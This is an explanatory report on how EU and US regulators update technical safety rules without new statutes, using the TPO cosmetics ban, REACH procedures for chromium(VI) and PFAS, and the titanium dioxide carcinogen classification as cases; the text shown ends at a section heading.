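# Updating technical rules without new legislation: chemicals, medicines, medical devices and frontier AI

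## Who can change a technical rule without a new law

In safety law, a legislature usually passes a statute that sets the aims, such as keeping toxic ingredients out of cosmetics or faulty implants out of patients, and names a body to fill in the detail. The detail consists of lists of substances, numerical limits, thresholds and test methods, and it goes out of date much sooner than the aims do. Most legal systems therefore let somebody other than the legislature change it: a government agency, a committee of national officials, a private standards body, or sometimes the regulated company itself. This arrangement is decades old in chemicals and medicines, but the problem is newer for artificial intelligence, where frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) change within months while a statute can take years to pass or amend.

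Legislators delegate partly so that they can concentrate on policy direction and stay out of "overly detailed and often highly technical debates", according to the official explanation in *The European Union's secondary law*, a page on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. But political choices remain the legislator's responsibility, a principle that EIPA, a training institute for European officials, restates in its commentary *Delegated act or implementing act*. In practice, technical details are hard to separate from political choices, as a 2025 dispute over nail polish showed.

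### One ingredient on one list

Trimethylbenzoyl diphenylphosphine oxide (TPO) makes gel nail polish harden under a lamp. The EU's Cosmetics Regulation, a 2009 statute, lists banned ingredients in Annex II and ingredients allowed under conditions in Annex III. Annex III let professionals use TPO in artificial nails at concentrations of up to 5%. On 12 May 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted the four-page *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/877* (2025), which deleted that entry and added TPO to Annex II as number 1731, along with twenty other new entries. The ban applied from 1 September 2025.

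Under the statute, once the EU classifies a substance as carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic for reproduction (CMR), a cosmetics ban must follow on the same date unless a company has applied for and obtained an exemption. Nobody had applied for an exemption for TPO, according to the European Commission's *Q&A* (2025) on the ban, and the Commission had no discretion to permit continued use. Twenty-five member states voted for the measure, one voted against and one abstained.

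The Commission also could not give nail salons time to use up their stock, because the statute contained no such provision for the two higher CMR categories and an update to a list cannot add one. Adding it took a new law, which the Commission had already proposed by August 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in June 2026 that withdraws the products faster than the Commission had wanted, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026). Parliament adopted the text on 22 October by 477 votes to 59. Under the law, a company that seeks no exemption has six months to stop placing a product on the market and twelve to sell off existing stock, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026). National ministers approved the law on 19 November, and it would be published before the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments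 back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

Delegation does not always save much time. The new law took at least fifteen months from proposal to final approval, and the update to the list took fourteen, from the first working-group discussion of TPO in March 2024 to adoption in May 2025. But delegation lets officials change dozens of entries repeatedly without reopening the debate about how much inconvenience to accept to protect public health.

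### The European instruments

The Commission drafts rules, the directly elected Parliament represents voters, and the Council brings together ministers from the member states. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

A delegated act can change the most, because it can amend parts of the statute itself. Article 290 of the consolidated EU treaty (European Union, 2020) allows a statute to empower the Commission to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of that statute. The legislators must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and only they can decide the essential elements. The Commission initiates and drafts the act. Parliament, by a majority of all its members, or the Council, by qualified majority, can then object within a period set by the statute.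 Either can also revoke the power if the statute allows it. If neither objects, the act takes effect and binds everyone it covers. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission several powers of this kind.

Implementing acts are as binding as delegated acts but have a narrower purpose. They set uniform conditions for applying a law under Article 291 of the treaty and, as the Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts* explains, they cannot modify the law that authorises them. The Commission again writes the draft, but a committee of member-state representatives, chaired by a non-voting Commission official, reviews it before adoption. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) provides for two procedures. In the advisory procedure, the Commission considers the committee's opinion but does not have to follow it. In the examination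 procedure, the usual one for health and safety, the committee votes by qualified majority, and the Commission must adopt a draft the committee approves and cannot adopt one it rejects.

Often there are not enough votes either to approve or to reject the draft. The committee then delivers "no opinion", and the Commission may normally adopt the draft, but not if it protects the health or safety of people, animals or plants. In those fields the Commission must either propose an amended draft within two months or submit the original within one month to an appeal committee, which also consists of member-state representatives and has two months to decide. If the appeal committee cannot decide either, the Commission may adopt the act. Member states have split in this way for years over genetically modified food, both in the first committee and on appeal. A deadlock therefore delays a safety rule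 by some months and leaves the Commission to make a decision that national governments preferred not to make.

Parliament has little power in this procedure. It can tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the powers in the statute. The Commission must then review the draft but may keep it unchanged. Where the statute provides for an urgent route, the Commission can adopt an act before the committee sees it. The act applies immediately for up to six months, and the committee receives it within fourteen days. If the committee votes no under the examination procedure, the Commission must repeal the act at once.

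The regulatory procedure with scrutiny is older and combines both kinds of check. It dates from a 2006 amendment to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 1999/468/EC* (1999). The Commission drafts a measure, and a committee of member states votes on it by qualified majority. If the committee agrees, Parliament and the Council each have three months to veto the measure. They may veto it only on listed grounds: the draft exceeds the Commission's powers, conflicts with the aim or content of the statute, or breaches proportionality or subsidiarity (the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves). Article 290 places no such limit on objections to a delegated act. If the committee does not agree, the proposal goes to the Council, which has two months to block it, and Parliament can still veto it within four months of receiving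 it. The procedure also has an urgent version, in which the measure applies immediately after the committee votes and the veto period shrinks to one month. Even after a veto, the Commission may keep such a measure in force provisionally on health, safety or environmental grounds.

The EU abolished this procedure for new laws in 2011 but kept it for older laws that refer to it. Parltrack, a database that follows EU legislation, records an agreement to convert 64 of those older laws to the newer instruments. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, still uses the old procedure for its annexes, and so does the Cosmetics Regulation. The title of a measure often shows which procedure was used, because delegated and implementing acts have those words in their names. The measure on TPO, made under the old procedure, is called simply a "Commission Regulation".

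Below these acts are harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a European standards body, such as CEN or CENELEC, drafts at the Commission's request. Experts from industry and elsewhere write the standard, national standards organisations vote on it, and the Commission can withhold legal effect by declining to publish a reference to it. Companies do not have to follow the standard, but a product that does is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Proving compliance another way is usually expensive enough that the standard works much like a rule. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, observe that harmonised standards "essentially enter EU law". Standards bodies nevertheless sell them. The European Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access, and the international bodies ISO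 and IEC have gone to court in response, which leaves the funding of the standards system uncertain.

The Commission can also write the technical requirements itself, as a common specification, when standards are missing or inadequate. It normally does this by implementing act, so a committee of member states can block it. This gives a common specification a stronger legal basis than a standard, but its effect on companies varies. Under some laws, following it only creates a presumption of compliance, while others require companies to follow it unless they can justify an equivalent solution.

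The last option is guidance, which the Commission, an agency or a group of national officials can write at any time. No other institution has a formal veto over it. Guidance is not binding, but it can still matter a good deal in practice. For example, the Commission issued its *Q&A* on TPO on 7 August 2025, less than four weeks before the ban took effect, because national authorities were interpreting the rule differently. In it, the Commission said that nail technicians could not use their remaining TPO gel on paying clients, although consumers could keep using theirs at home. Many salon owners will have learned their obligations from the *Q&A* without reading the regulation.

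### The American instruments

United States agencies have fewer tools for changing rules and face different checks. No committee of state governments votes on a federal safety rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a draft, accepts written comments from anyone, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule with its reasons. Opponents can then ask a court to strike down the rule as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. The prospect of a lawsuit affects how much evidence the agency gathers beforehand and how long the rulemaking takes.

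| Instrument | Who starts it | Who can block it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with public comment | The agency, sometimes after a petition or on instructions from Congress | The White House, when it reviews major drafts; Congress, by a resolution that the president signs; the courts | Yes, everyone it covers |
| Order to one company | The agency, under a specific power in a statute | The company, by appeal within the agency or in court | Yes, that company only |
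| Recognised standard | A standards body writes it and the agency recognises it | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing recognition | Usually not, but following it makes compliance easier to show |
| Guidance | The agency | No outside body has a routine veto | No |

The European instruments above all apply to a whole market, and none closely resembles an order to one company. Such an order can be quick because the agency deals with only one product and one opponent, but it needs a separate order for each competitor with the same problem.

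### Lag, proof and capture

Procedures as different as these can be compared by their update lag, which is the time from the first good evidence that a rule is out of date to the day companies must comply with the new one. Update lag has three parts. Detection time runs from that first evidence until somebody with the power to start a change formally proposes one. Decision time runs from the proposal to adoption, and transition time runs from adoption to the day companies must comply.

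TPO shows how long the stages take together. Sweden's chemicals authority proposed the stricter classification in a dossier dated 30 June 2020. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) opened a public consultation on 24 August, a date that CosmeticOBS's *TPO* (2025) calls the first serious indication of what was coming. ECHA's scientific committee adopted its opinion under fifteen months after the dossier, on 16 September 2021, the date given in the agency's *Background document to RAC opinion on diphenyl(2,4,6-trimethylbenzoyl)phosphine oxide* (2021). The Commission took another twenty-five months to turn that opinion into a delegated act, on 19 October 2023. The classification, and with it the cosmetics ban, applied twenty-two months later. The process took five years and two months from dossier to ban, not counting the time for detection.

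Detection is the hardest stage to put a date on, because people disagree about when the evidence became good. In 2015 the EU's scientific committee on consumer safety had judged TPO safe in professional nail gels at up to 5%. Someone who trusts that opinion will date detection later than someone who thinks the committee missed a warning. The boundary between decision and transition also depends on which act counts as the decision. Companies had less than four months to adapt after the cosmetics regulation of May 2025, but those that noticed the earlier classification, which made the ban inevitable, had almost two years.

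The evidence threshold is how much proof a decision-maker needs before it may change a requirement. Opening an investigation normally takes much weaker proof than acting. A national authority can start the EU classification process by filing a reasoned dossier, but the Commission needs a scientific assessment that places the substance in a category before it can act. The categories reflect the strength of the evidence, with 2 for suspected effects, 1B for presumed effects and 1A for effects known in humans. Who has to supply the proof can matter as much as how much proof the law requires. In category 2, a favourable safety opinion was enough to keep an ingredient on the market. When TPO moved from category 2 to 1B, the old opinion no longer counted, and a company that wanted an exemption had to supply a full dossier, win a new favourable opinion and show that no alternative existed. Manufacturers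 could argue that fully hardened gel exposes nobody to TPO, but only in such an application.

Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator's decisions toward the interests of the industry it regulates. Researchers disagree about how common it is, but the ways it can happen are well known. Some agencies depend on fees from the companies they supervise. Officials may come from the industry or hope to work there later, and in standards committees the industry's own employees draft the standards. Lewis and colleagues note that large multinationals supply most of the participants because they can afford teams of experienced experts, which charities, universities and small firms struggle to match.

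Companies can also influence a rule more subtly, through the information they give the regulator. They usually know most about their own products, and the regulator has to work from what they disclose. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *CLH report for diphenyl(2,4,6-trimethylbenzoyl)phosphine oxide* (2020), which began the TPO case, carries a note on its cover that IGM Resins, a manufacturer of ingredients for light-cured coatings, wrote the first draft. Yet the process ended in a stricter classification, and ECHA's committee marked its own evaluation separately from the submitted text. Writing the first draft gave industry a way to influence the outcome, but on this evidence it did not change the outcome in industry's favour.

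Finally, companies can bypass the technical procedure by lobbying for a new law. Those with no chance of changing the TPO classification in 2025 could still push for more lenient legislation, and the 2026 law gave cosmetics makers the withdrawal periods that the Commission had been unable to grant. The Commission justified these periods by saying that the old framework gave businesses, especially small ones, too little flexibility. Parliament's negotiators accepted the periods but shortened them. The negotiations were public and voters can hold the institutions involved to account, which is much less true of a standards committee.

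## EU chemicals law: the lists of authorised and restricted substances

The EU removed TPO from nail salons under a law on cosmetics, but it regulates chemicals in general under REACH, a 2006 regulation whose name stands for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance each year must register it with ECHA and supply data on its hazards, under the statute's principle of "no data, no market". REACH also has two annexes that the Commission can amend without a new law. Annex XIV lists substances that companies may use only with an authorisation, which is permission for a named company and a stated use. Annex XVII lists restrictions, which are bans or conditions that apply to everyone.

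ECHA, based in Helsinki, runs both procedures but does not make the decisions. It influences them through two committees of independent experts. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC), which also assessed TPO, judges how dangerous a substance is and how much of it reaches people and the environment. The Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC) judges the costs and benefits of a measure and whether substitutes exist.

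In practice, the two committees settle most of the facts. The Commission does not have to follow their opinions, but EU courts let it depart from them only if it has a further opinion from the same committee or other evidence of at least equal weight. The Commission had apparently never relied on such other evidence when drafting authorisations, according to the *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, which closed an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the official who investigates poor administration in EU institutions.

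### Annex XIV: permission for one company at a time

A substance reaches Annex XIV in stages. First, a member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, files a dossier to argue that it is a "substance of very high concern". The term covers substances in the two higher CMR categories, substances that persist in the environment, build up in living things and are toxic, and others of equivalent concern, such as some that disrupt hormones. If there are objections, ECHA's Member State Committee, which consists of national representatives, must agree unanimously. If it cannot, the matter goes to the Commission. Substances that qualify go on the candidate list, which has more than 250 entries. Listing places only modest duties on companies, mainly to tell customers that a product contains the substance.

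At least every second year, ECHA recommends some of these candidates for Annex XIV. It prioritises substances that persist and accumulate, that companies use in large volumes, or that are released widely during use. The Commission then drafts a regulation under the regulatory procedure with scrutiny. Each new entry carries a sunset date, after which nobody may use the substance without an authorisation, and an application deadline at least eighteen months earlier.

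An applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the socio-economic benefits of continued use outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Only the second route is available for substances with no known safe level of exposure, which include many carcinogens. RAC and SEAC have ten months to draft their opinions on an application. The Commission then has three months to prepare a draft decision, and the member states vote on it in the REACH Committee under the examination procedure. An authorisation comes with conditions and a date by which the company must justify it again.

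On paper this is a demanding standard for industry, because the company has to prove its case. The EU courts have held that an applicant "bears the risk of any impossibility of establishing" that it meets the conditions, and that the Commission may accept only negligible uncertainty. But a company that applies before the deadline may keep using the substance past the sunset date until the Commission decides, without approval and without the conditions that an authorisation would impose. An applicant with a weak case therefore has good reason to welcome delay.

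### Annex XVII: bans and conditions for everyone

Public authorities have to make the case for a restriction. Article 68(1) of REACH allows one where there is "an unacceptable risk to human health or the environment" that needs action across the EU. The regulation does not define "unacceptable" numerically, for example as a number of deaths or a concentration in water, but it requires the decision to take account of the socio-economic impact, including the availability of alternatives. The same risk can therefore be acceptable in one use, such as a heart implant, but not in another, such as ski wax.

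A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, announces that it is preparing a restriction proposal and then has twelve months to submit a dossier. The dossier must describe the hazard and the exposure, and explain why the EU as a whole should act. The committees check that it is complete, ECHA publishes it, and anyone can comment for six months. RAC has nine months from publication to give its opinion and SEAC has twelve, including sixty days for comments on its draft. The Commission must prepare a draft amendment to Annex XVII within three months of receiving SEAC's opinion, and explain in detail any departure from the committees' advice. The REACH Committee votes, and Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. If everyone met these deadlines, a restriction would take roughly three years from announcement to adoption.

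If a substance meets the criteria for CMR category 1A or 1B and consumers could use it, Article 68(2) lets the Commission propose a restriction on consumer use without a dossier, an opinion from RAC or SEAC, or an estimate of how much of the substance reaches consumers. The committee vote and veto period still apply. The reasoning for skipping the other steps is that the classification already establishes a serious hazard, and that consumers, unlike factory workers, have no training or protective equipment.

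In 2018 the Commission used this route to limit 33 substances in clothing, other textiles and shoes with a single regulation, but it had opened a public consultation on the idea three years earlier, in October 2015. The route also requires substances to be classified first, which can take years, as it did for TPO. Because so much follows automatically from a classification, companies have strong reasons to contest it, if necessary in court.

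### The three-month deadline

In 2023 the Ombudsman asked the Commission how long it took, after receiving ECHA's opinion, to submit a first draft to the REACH Committee. The figures in the Commission's *Reply by the Commission to the European Ombudsman's Own initiative inquiry* cover the period from the start of REACH to the end of November 2023.

| Decision | Cases | Statutory deadline | Average of the five fastest | Overall average | Average of the five slowest |
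|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding substances to Annex XIV | 8 regulations | None | 10 months | 14.9 months | 21 months |
| Granting or refusing an authorisation | 228 applications | 3 months | 2.9 months | 14.5 months | 34.7 months |
| Adding a restriction under Article 68(1) | 30 restrictions | 3 months | 3 months | 9.9 months | 24.9 months |

These figures cover only the Commission's drafting. For authorisations, negotiations in the REACH Committee take additional time. Some applications had a final decision within twelve months of the committees' opinions, while others took more than thirty months and the longest took fifty-four, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* of 17 October 2024. The Ombudsman focused on authorisations because they make up most of the work under REACH. After inspecting twelve application files,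 the Ombudsman concluded that the Commission's systematic failure to meet the three-month deadline was maladministration.

The Commission did not dispute the delays. It told the European Ombudsman's inquiry that the deadline legislators set in 2006 had proved "certainly unrealistic", because files were complex and it had to assess each application thoroughly. Its environment and industry departments share responsibility for REACH and have to agree on every draft. Court rulings forced the Commission to reassess all pending applications. Parliament passed resolutions against some drafts, and member states sent comments late or could not form a majority.

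Some of this is persuasive, particularly the effect of the court rulings, which nobody could have planned for. But the fastest five authorisations and the fastest five restrictions averaged about three months, so the deadline was achievable for simple files. The Commission itself said that internal measures it introduced in 2018 to meet the deadline had worked only for uncontroversial files. The delay seems to arise mainly where there is disagreement, which a longer deadline would not resolve.

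The European Ombudsman argued that much of the disagreement should never have lasted so long. In her view, if serious doubts remain about an application, the company has failed to prove its case and the Commission should refuse authorisation. But ECHA's initial check established only whether "all the boxes have been ticked", and doubts about an application's content could persist for years while the company kept using the substance. The Ombudsman could not rule out that some companies submitted applications with too little detail to gain this extra time. She recommended that RAC and SEAC flag inadequate applications early so that the Commission could dismiss them.

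In its answer of 30 January 2025, the Commission objected that RAC and SEAC had supported almost every application so far, and that refusing an applicant with two favourable opinions would invite a lawsuit. It denied having been lenient, but also said that it "no longer" used conditions to repair applications that it should have refused, which suggests that it once had. The European Ombudsman found this account inconsistent, noted that the Commission had no clear plan to reduce delays, and maintained the finding of maladministration. An Ombudsman's finding does not bind the Commission, so there is still no effective sanction for missing the statutory deadline.

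The inquiry also examined the transparency of the REACH Committee. The committee deliberates in confidence, and the Commission had refused a request to disclose how individual member states voted, so outsiders would have had little evidence of whether a government was delaying a decision on behalf of a national manufacturer. The Commission agreed to publish fuller summaries of the meetings, which was the only recommendation it clearly accepted.

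Applicants can influence the conditions of an authorisation as well as its timing. From 2022, in seven files on two detergent-like substances that disrupt hormones, the Commission considered ECHA's recommended safeguards "very burdensome and disproportionate". It replaced them with an obligation to reduce the quantity used each year, based on figures that the companies supplied. Most of the uses were medical or pharmaceutical, and the applicants included Roche, Abbott and Siemens. The member states supported the change, which may have been sensible for diagnostic tests that patients need. But nobody asked ECHA to assess the new condition, because the Commission regarded the companies' figures as purely factual.

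### Chromium(VI): more applicants than the system could handle

Chromium trioxide is the active ingredient in most chrome-plating baths. It is a compound of hexavalent chromium, or chromium(VI), a form of the metal that causes lung cancer. Finished parts such as taps and hydraulic cylinders are coated with ordinary metallic chromium, so the people mainly at risk are those who work at the baths or live near the plant.

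The substance went on the candidate list in December 2010 and on Annex XIV in April 2013. Companies had until March 2016 to apply, and the sunset date was September 2017. Many chrome platers are small workshops, and few of these could easily prepare their own application. REACH allows a supplier to apply for uses further down its supply chain, and a group of suppliers led by Chemservice did this for a large part of the market. The Commission granted their authorisation in December 2020, more than three years after the sunset date.

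By then the courts had begun to tighten the rules. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled an authorisation for lead chromate pigments, in a case brought by Sweden, because the Commission had not properly considered reliable information that alternatives existed. The Commission then asked for substitution plans (timetables for moving to another substance or process) in seven pending applications, five of which concerned chromium(VI) compounds. The companies had six months to reply, but the Commission extended the deadline in five of the seven cases because of the pandemic.

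In the second and more damaging ruling, in April 2023, the Court of Justice annulled the Chemservice authorisation at the European Parliament's request. RAC had warned that the application had too many gaps to allow an assessment of the risk, and the Court found that the Commission had not taken proper account of that uncertainty. The joint application was affordable because it covered hundreds of workshops, but it could hardly describe the exposure in each one, which made it legally weak.

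Workshops that had relied on their supplier's authorisation now needed their own. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that neither it nor ECHA had the capacity to handle the "huge influx of applications", which it attributed to the listing of substances used in many industries. In the Commission's figures, four of the five slowest authorisation files concern chromium trioxide, including one from Dornbracht, a German maker of bathroom taps. One of the five fastest also concerns chromium trioxide, so the substance alone does not explain the delays.

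In 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction instead, and ECHA completed its proposal in April 2025. *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal* (Szombathy, 2026) reported that the opinions of RAC and SEAC became public in December 2026. The restriction would limit workers' exposure and emissions to the environment, and any company that kept within the limits could use the substances. RAC found too little evidence that chromium(VI) has a safe level of exposure and recommended stricter conditions than ECHA had proposed. SEAC considered two of the options proportionate, preferred the more ambitious one, and thought anything stricter would probably cost too much for what it achieved. The Commission and the member states will have to choose the actual limits.

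A restriction eliminates the queue because a single rule replaces hundreds of applications, but it also removes the check for alternatives that authorisation was meant to provide. A plater seeking an authorisation on socio-economic grounds has to show that no suitable alternative exists, and has to show it again at the review date. Under a restriction based on exposure limits, the same plater has to measure its air and its emissions, and can keep using chromium trioxide even after its competitors have found a substitute. If a better process appears, public authorities will have to gather the evidence and amend Annex XVII. The restriction may still be better for workers, since a limit that applies to every workshop protects more people than conditions that are delayed for years while applications are pending.

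The Commission told the Ombudsman that authorisation had proved too burdensome to achieve its aims efficiently, especially for widely used substances, and that it was now more cautious about adding substances to Annex XIV.

### PFAS: one dossier for thousands of substances

Restrictions can also become overloaded. Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are synthetic chemicals known as "forever chemicals" because their strong carbon-fluorine bonds mean they hardly break down. They repel water, grease and dirt and withstand heat. About 10,000 are known, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), an audit of how well the EU protects people from these chemicals. Research over the past decade has linked exposure to cancer, reduced fertility and weaker responses to some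 vaccines.

Estimates of the cost of forever chemicals in Europe are large, but they cover different things. *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’* (Huppe, 2026) puts the associated healthcare costs at between €52 billion and €84 billion a year. *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050* (Weizman, 2026) reported in January that a Commission study put the cost of pollution and health effects at €440 billion or more by mid-century.

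The EU restricted its first PFAS in 2006 and then dealt with others a few at a time. The European Court of Auditors found that each restriction has taken five years on average. PFHxA, a PFAS used in textiles and food packaging, was typical. Germany submitted the dossier in December 2019, the two committees finished in December 2021, and the Commission adopted the restriction in September 2024. This approach was too slow to cover thousands of substances. Manufacturers could also replace a banned PFAS with a close relative that was still legal and possibly just as harmful, which regulators call "regrettable substitution".

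Lack of data made matters worse. Many PFAS have never gone through REACH registration, which exempts small volumes and polymers such as PTFE, the non-stick coating on frying pans. Authorities cannot easily prove that a substance poses an unacceptable risk when nobody has had to test it. The European Court of Auditors concluded that the principle of "no data, no market" had remained largely theoretical for PFAS.

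Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway therefore proposed to restrict all PFAS in all uses, with temporary exemptions where no substitute was ready. They announced the plan in 2020, published their formal notice of intent in July 2021 and submitted a dossier in 2023. Their central argument was that every PFAS either persists in the environment or breaks down into one that does, so any continuing emission adds to the total in soil and water. This allowed them to argue that the risk was unacceptable without proving that each substance was toxic, which reduced the evidence needed for most PFAS.

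The socio-economic analysis grew accordingly. SEAC had to consider whether substitutes existed for raincoats, refrigerants, medical devices, semiconductors and many other products, whose manufacturers each made their own claims about what was possible. The statute required SEAC's opinion by March 2024, twelve months after the dossier was published. According to *Universal PFAS Restriction*, an account of the process by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific, SEAC adopted the final version on 19 November 2026, more than two and a half years late and five years and four months after the notice of intent.

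The Commission now has to write its proposal. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected date for new legislation, which would be close to the three-month deadline. If the Commission took as long as its average for its five slowest restrictions, the draft would arrive in December 2028. The committee vote and the veto period would follow, and then a transition, which the dossier set at eighteen months for uses without an exemption. Even with a draft in early 2027 and adoption by the end of that year, the first bans would apply in mid-2029, eight years after the notice of intent, and exempted uses would have years more.

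If the five countries had submitted separate dossiers, at five years for each restriction, most PFAS would have remained unrestricted well into the second half of the century, and manufacturers would have had time to switch to others. But no new EU procedure to restrict any PFAS has begun since the single dossier appeared, according to the European Court of Auditors, so even uses that almost nobody defends have had to wait for SEAC to finish with the difficult ones. Some governments have introduced their own bans. France, for example, has banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing since January 2026. Companies selling across Europe therefore face different rules in different countries, which a single EU restriction was supposed to prevent.

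The auditors asked the Commission to speed up its decision on the proposal by 2027, without saying what the decision should be, and to shorten the procedures for harmful PFAS in general by 2029. They also found that a third of member states had carried out no targeted checks on companies' compliance with chemicals law for PFAS between 2020 and 2025, so a faster restriction would protect people in those countries only if it were also enforced.

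### Lobbying, and a revision still to come

Industry had a great deal at stake in the PFAS file and a legal right to take part. ECHA's six-month consultation in 2023 drew more than 5,600 comments from over 4,400 companies, organisations and individuals. The authorities needed much of this information, since only manufacturers know exactly where a fluorinated seal sits inside a machine and what happens when they try another material. But the committees also had to check thousands of claims, most of them from parties with an interest in the outcome. Trying to be fair to everyone can delay a decision by years, even when nobody acts improperly.

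Journalists from sixteen countries examined the lobbying campaign outside the consultation. Their Forever Lobbying Project, which the French newspaper *Le Monde* coordinated, obtained thousands of documents, many through freedom-of-information requests, and published its findings in January 2025. Working with academics, the journalists tested the arguments that companies and trade associations had made to officials and judged many of them exaggerated, misleading or unsupported. For example, manufacturers had said that fluoropolymers, the group of plastics that includes PTFE, met OECD criteria for "polymers of low concern", but the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had never finalised any such criteria.

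Producers argue that there is a scientific case for treating fluoropolymers separately from other PFAS, because the molecules are too large to enter living cells and the emissions come mostly from production, where better equipment can control them. They add that the fluoropolymers used in chips, batteries and medical devices have no adequate substitute yet, and that a broad ban would send production to countries with weaker rules. Supporters of the restriction answer that making these plastics has relied on smaller PFAS that do enter the body, and that disposal can release more.

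The proposal moved in industry's direction. In August 2025 the five authorities published an updated version that assessed eight further sectors, among them military equipment and machinery seals. For some uses, including semiconductors, they considered allowing production to continue under strict emission controls instead of banning it after a fixed period. Many companies had asked for this, but the outcome alone does not show whether officials gave way to industry or learned about uses they had missed, as they should in a consultation. Industry benefited more clearly from the extra time, because companies could go on selling most PFAS while the committees worked through the comments. The European Court of Auditors criticised the delay but did not examine the economic effects of restricting PFAS, so its criticism does not settle the dispute over costs.

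In its chemicals strategy of October 2020, the Commission promised to address the underlying procedures by revising REACH. One idea was to extend the shortcut in Article 68(2) to more kinds of hazard, such as hormone disruption, and to products for professional users. The revision needs a new law, and the proposal, first planned for 2022, has been delayed repeatedly. In September 2025 the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the analysis behind new laws, gave the draft impact assessment a negative opinion, and the Commission missed its target of publishing the proposal by the end of that year. By then it was presenting the revision largely as a way to simplify the rules and help the chemical industry compete. The procedures were still in force when the auditors criticised them in their November 2026 report.

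Meanwhile the Commission has tried to make better use of the existing law. In 2022 it published a restrictions roadmap, which listed groups of substances it intended to restrict, including PFAS, flame retardants, bisphenols and PVC. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, and the European Environmental Bureau reviewed the roadmap's 22 files and found that nearly two thirds were effectively frozen. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules, but their finding fits the Commission's own figures on delay. *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe* (Szombathy, 2026) reports that a 2026 update replaced the broad entry on PVC and its additives with follow-up on specific groups of substances. Smaller files should be easier to finish, but they will also make it easier for manufacturers to switch to substances that the restrictions don't cover.

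## Titanium dioxide: a chemical classification struck down by the courts

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paints, plastics, paper, medicines and toys. In 2020 the EU classified certain powders of it as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. Makers and users of the pigment challenged the classification, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment on appeal in August 2025. Both courts objected mainly to how RAC, ECHA's risk assessment committee, had checked a single study on rats, and neither found the powder safe.

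### How the list changes

The list belongs to a 2008 statute on classification, labelling and packaging, known as CLP. For the most serious hazards, including cancer, CLP requires every supplier in the EU to use the same classification and warnings. A classification describes a hazard, which is the harm a substance can cause, but not the risk, which also depends on how much of the substance people take in. An authority can therefore propose a classification without estimating how many workers breathe the dust or what a warning would cost industry.

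*Titanium dioxide*, by the law firm Altius, explains that national authorities, manufacturers, importers and companies that use the substance can submit a proposal. ECHA publishes the proposal for comment, RAC gives an opinion, and the Commission makes the final decision in a delegated act. The Commission amends the list in batches. The batch that included titanium dioxide added 17 entries, changed 12 and deleted two, according to Verisk 3E, a compliance information company.

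### Tumours in rats

In May 2016 the French health and safety agency ANSES proposed to classify titanium dioxide in category 1B, as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation. That classification would have made consumer products containing the substance eligible for the shortcut to a restriction under Article 68(2) of REACH.

The case for classification rested on animal studies. ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017) describes two main inhalation studies. In 1985 Lee and colleagues found benign lung tumours in rats of both sexes that had breathed particles a few hundred nanometres across. In 1995 Heinrich and colleagues used much smaller particles, of 15 to 40 nanometres, and found malignant lung tumours in female rats but not in mice. ANSES rated the Heinrich study lower in quality because the researchers tested only females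 and varied the concentration during the experiment, but it relied on the results because they agreed with other studies. Studies of exposed workers did not suggest a link with cancer, although all of them had weaknesses.

The consultation drew 514 comments. Industry unanimously opposed any classification, and 132 of the comments referred to submissions by two titanium dioxide industry groups or the German chemical industry association. Of the five member states that commented, four broadly agreed with France and one thought the evidence justified only category 2, for suspected carcinogens. RAC also chose category 2, by consensus, on 14 September 2017.

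One of industry's main objections was "lung overload". Lungs clear dust with the help of macrophages, cells that engulf particles. If a rat inhales enough dust, this clearance breaks down, particles accumulate, and the resulting inflammation can lead to tumours. Other dusts that dissolve poorly and have little chemical toxicity can have the same effect, so tumours in a badly overloaded lung may be due more to the dose than to titanium dioxide itself. Manufacturers said that the top concentration in the Lee study, 250 milligrams per cubic metre of air, clearly exceeded what the animals could tolerate. Much then depended on whether the overload in the Heinrich study had stayed within acceptable limits, and RAC concluded that it had.

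The Commission consulted the public on a draft in early 2019 and adopted the delegated act on 4 October. The act narrowed the entry to powder in which at least 1% of the particles measure 10 micrometres or less, small enough to inhale. An attached note, quoted in the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), explained that the hazard arises only when people inhale enough dust to seriously impair the lungs' ability to clear it. In Parliament, Zalewska (2020) put forward *Motion for a resolution on the Commission delegated regulation* on behalf of the conservative ECR group. No veto followed, and the act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 18 February 2020.

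### The density of clumped dust

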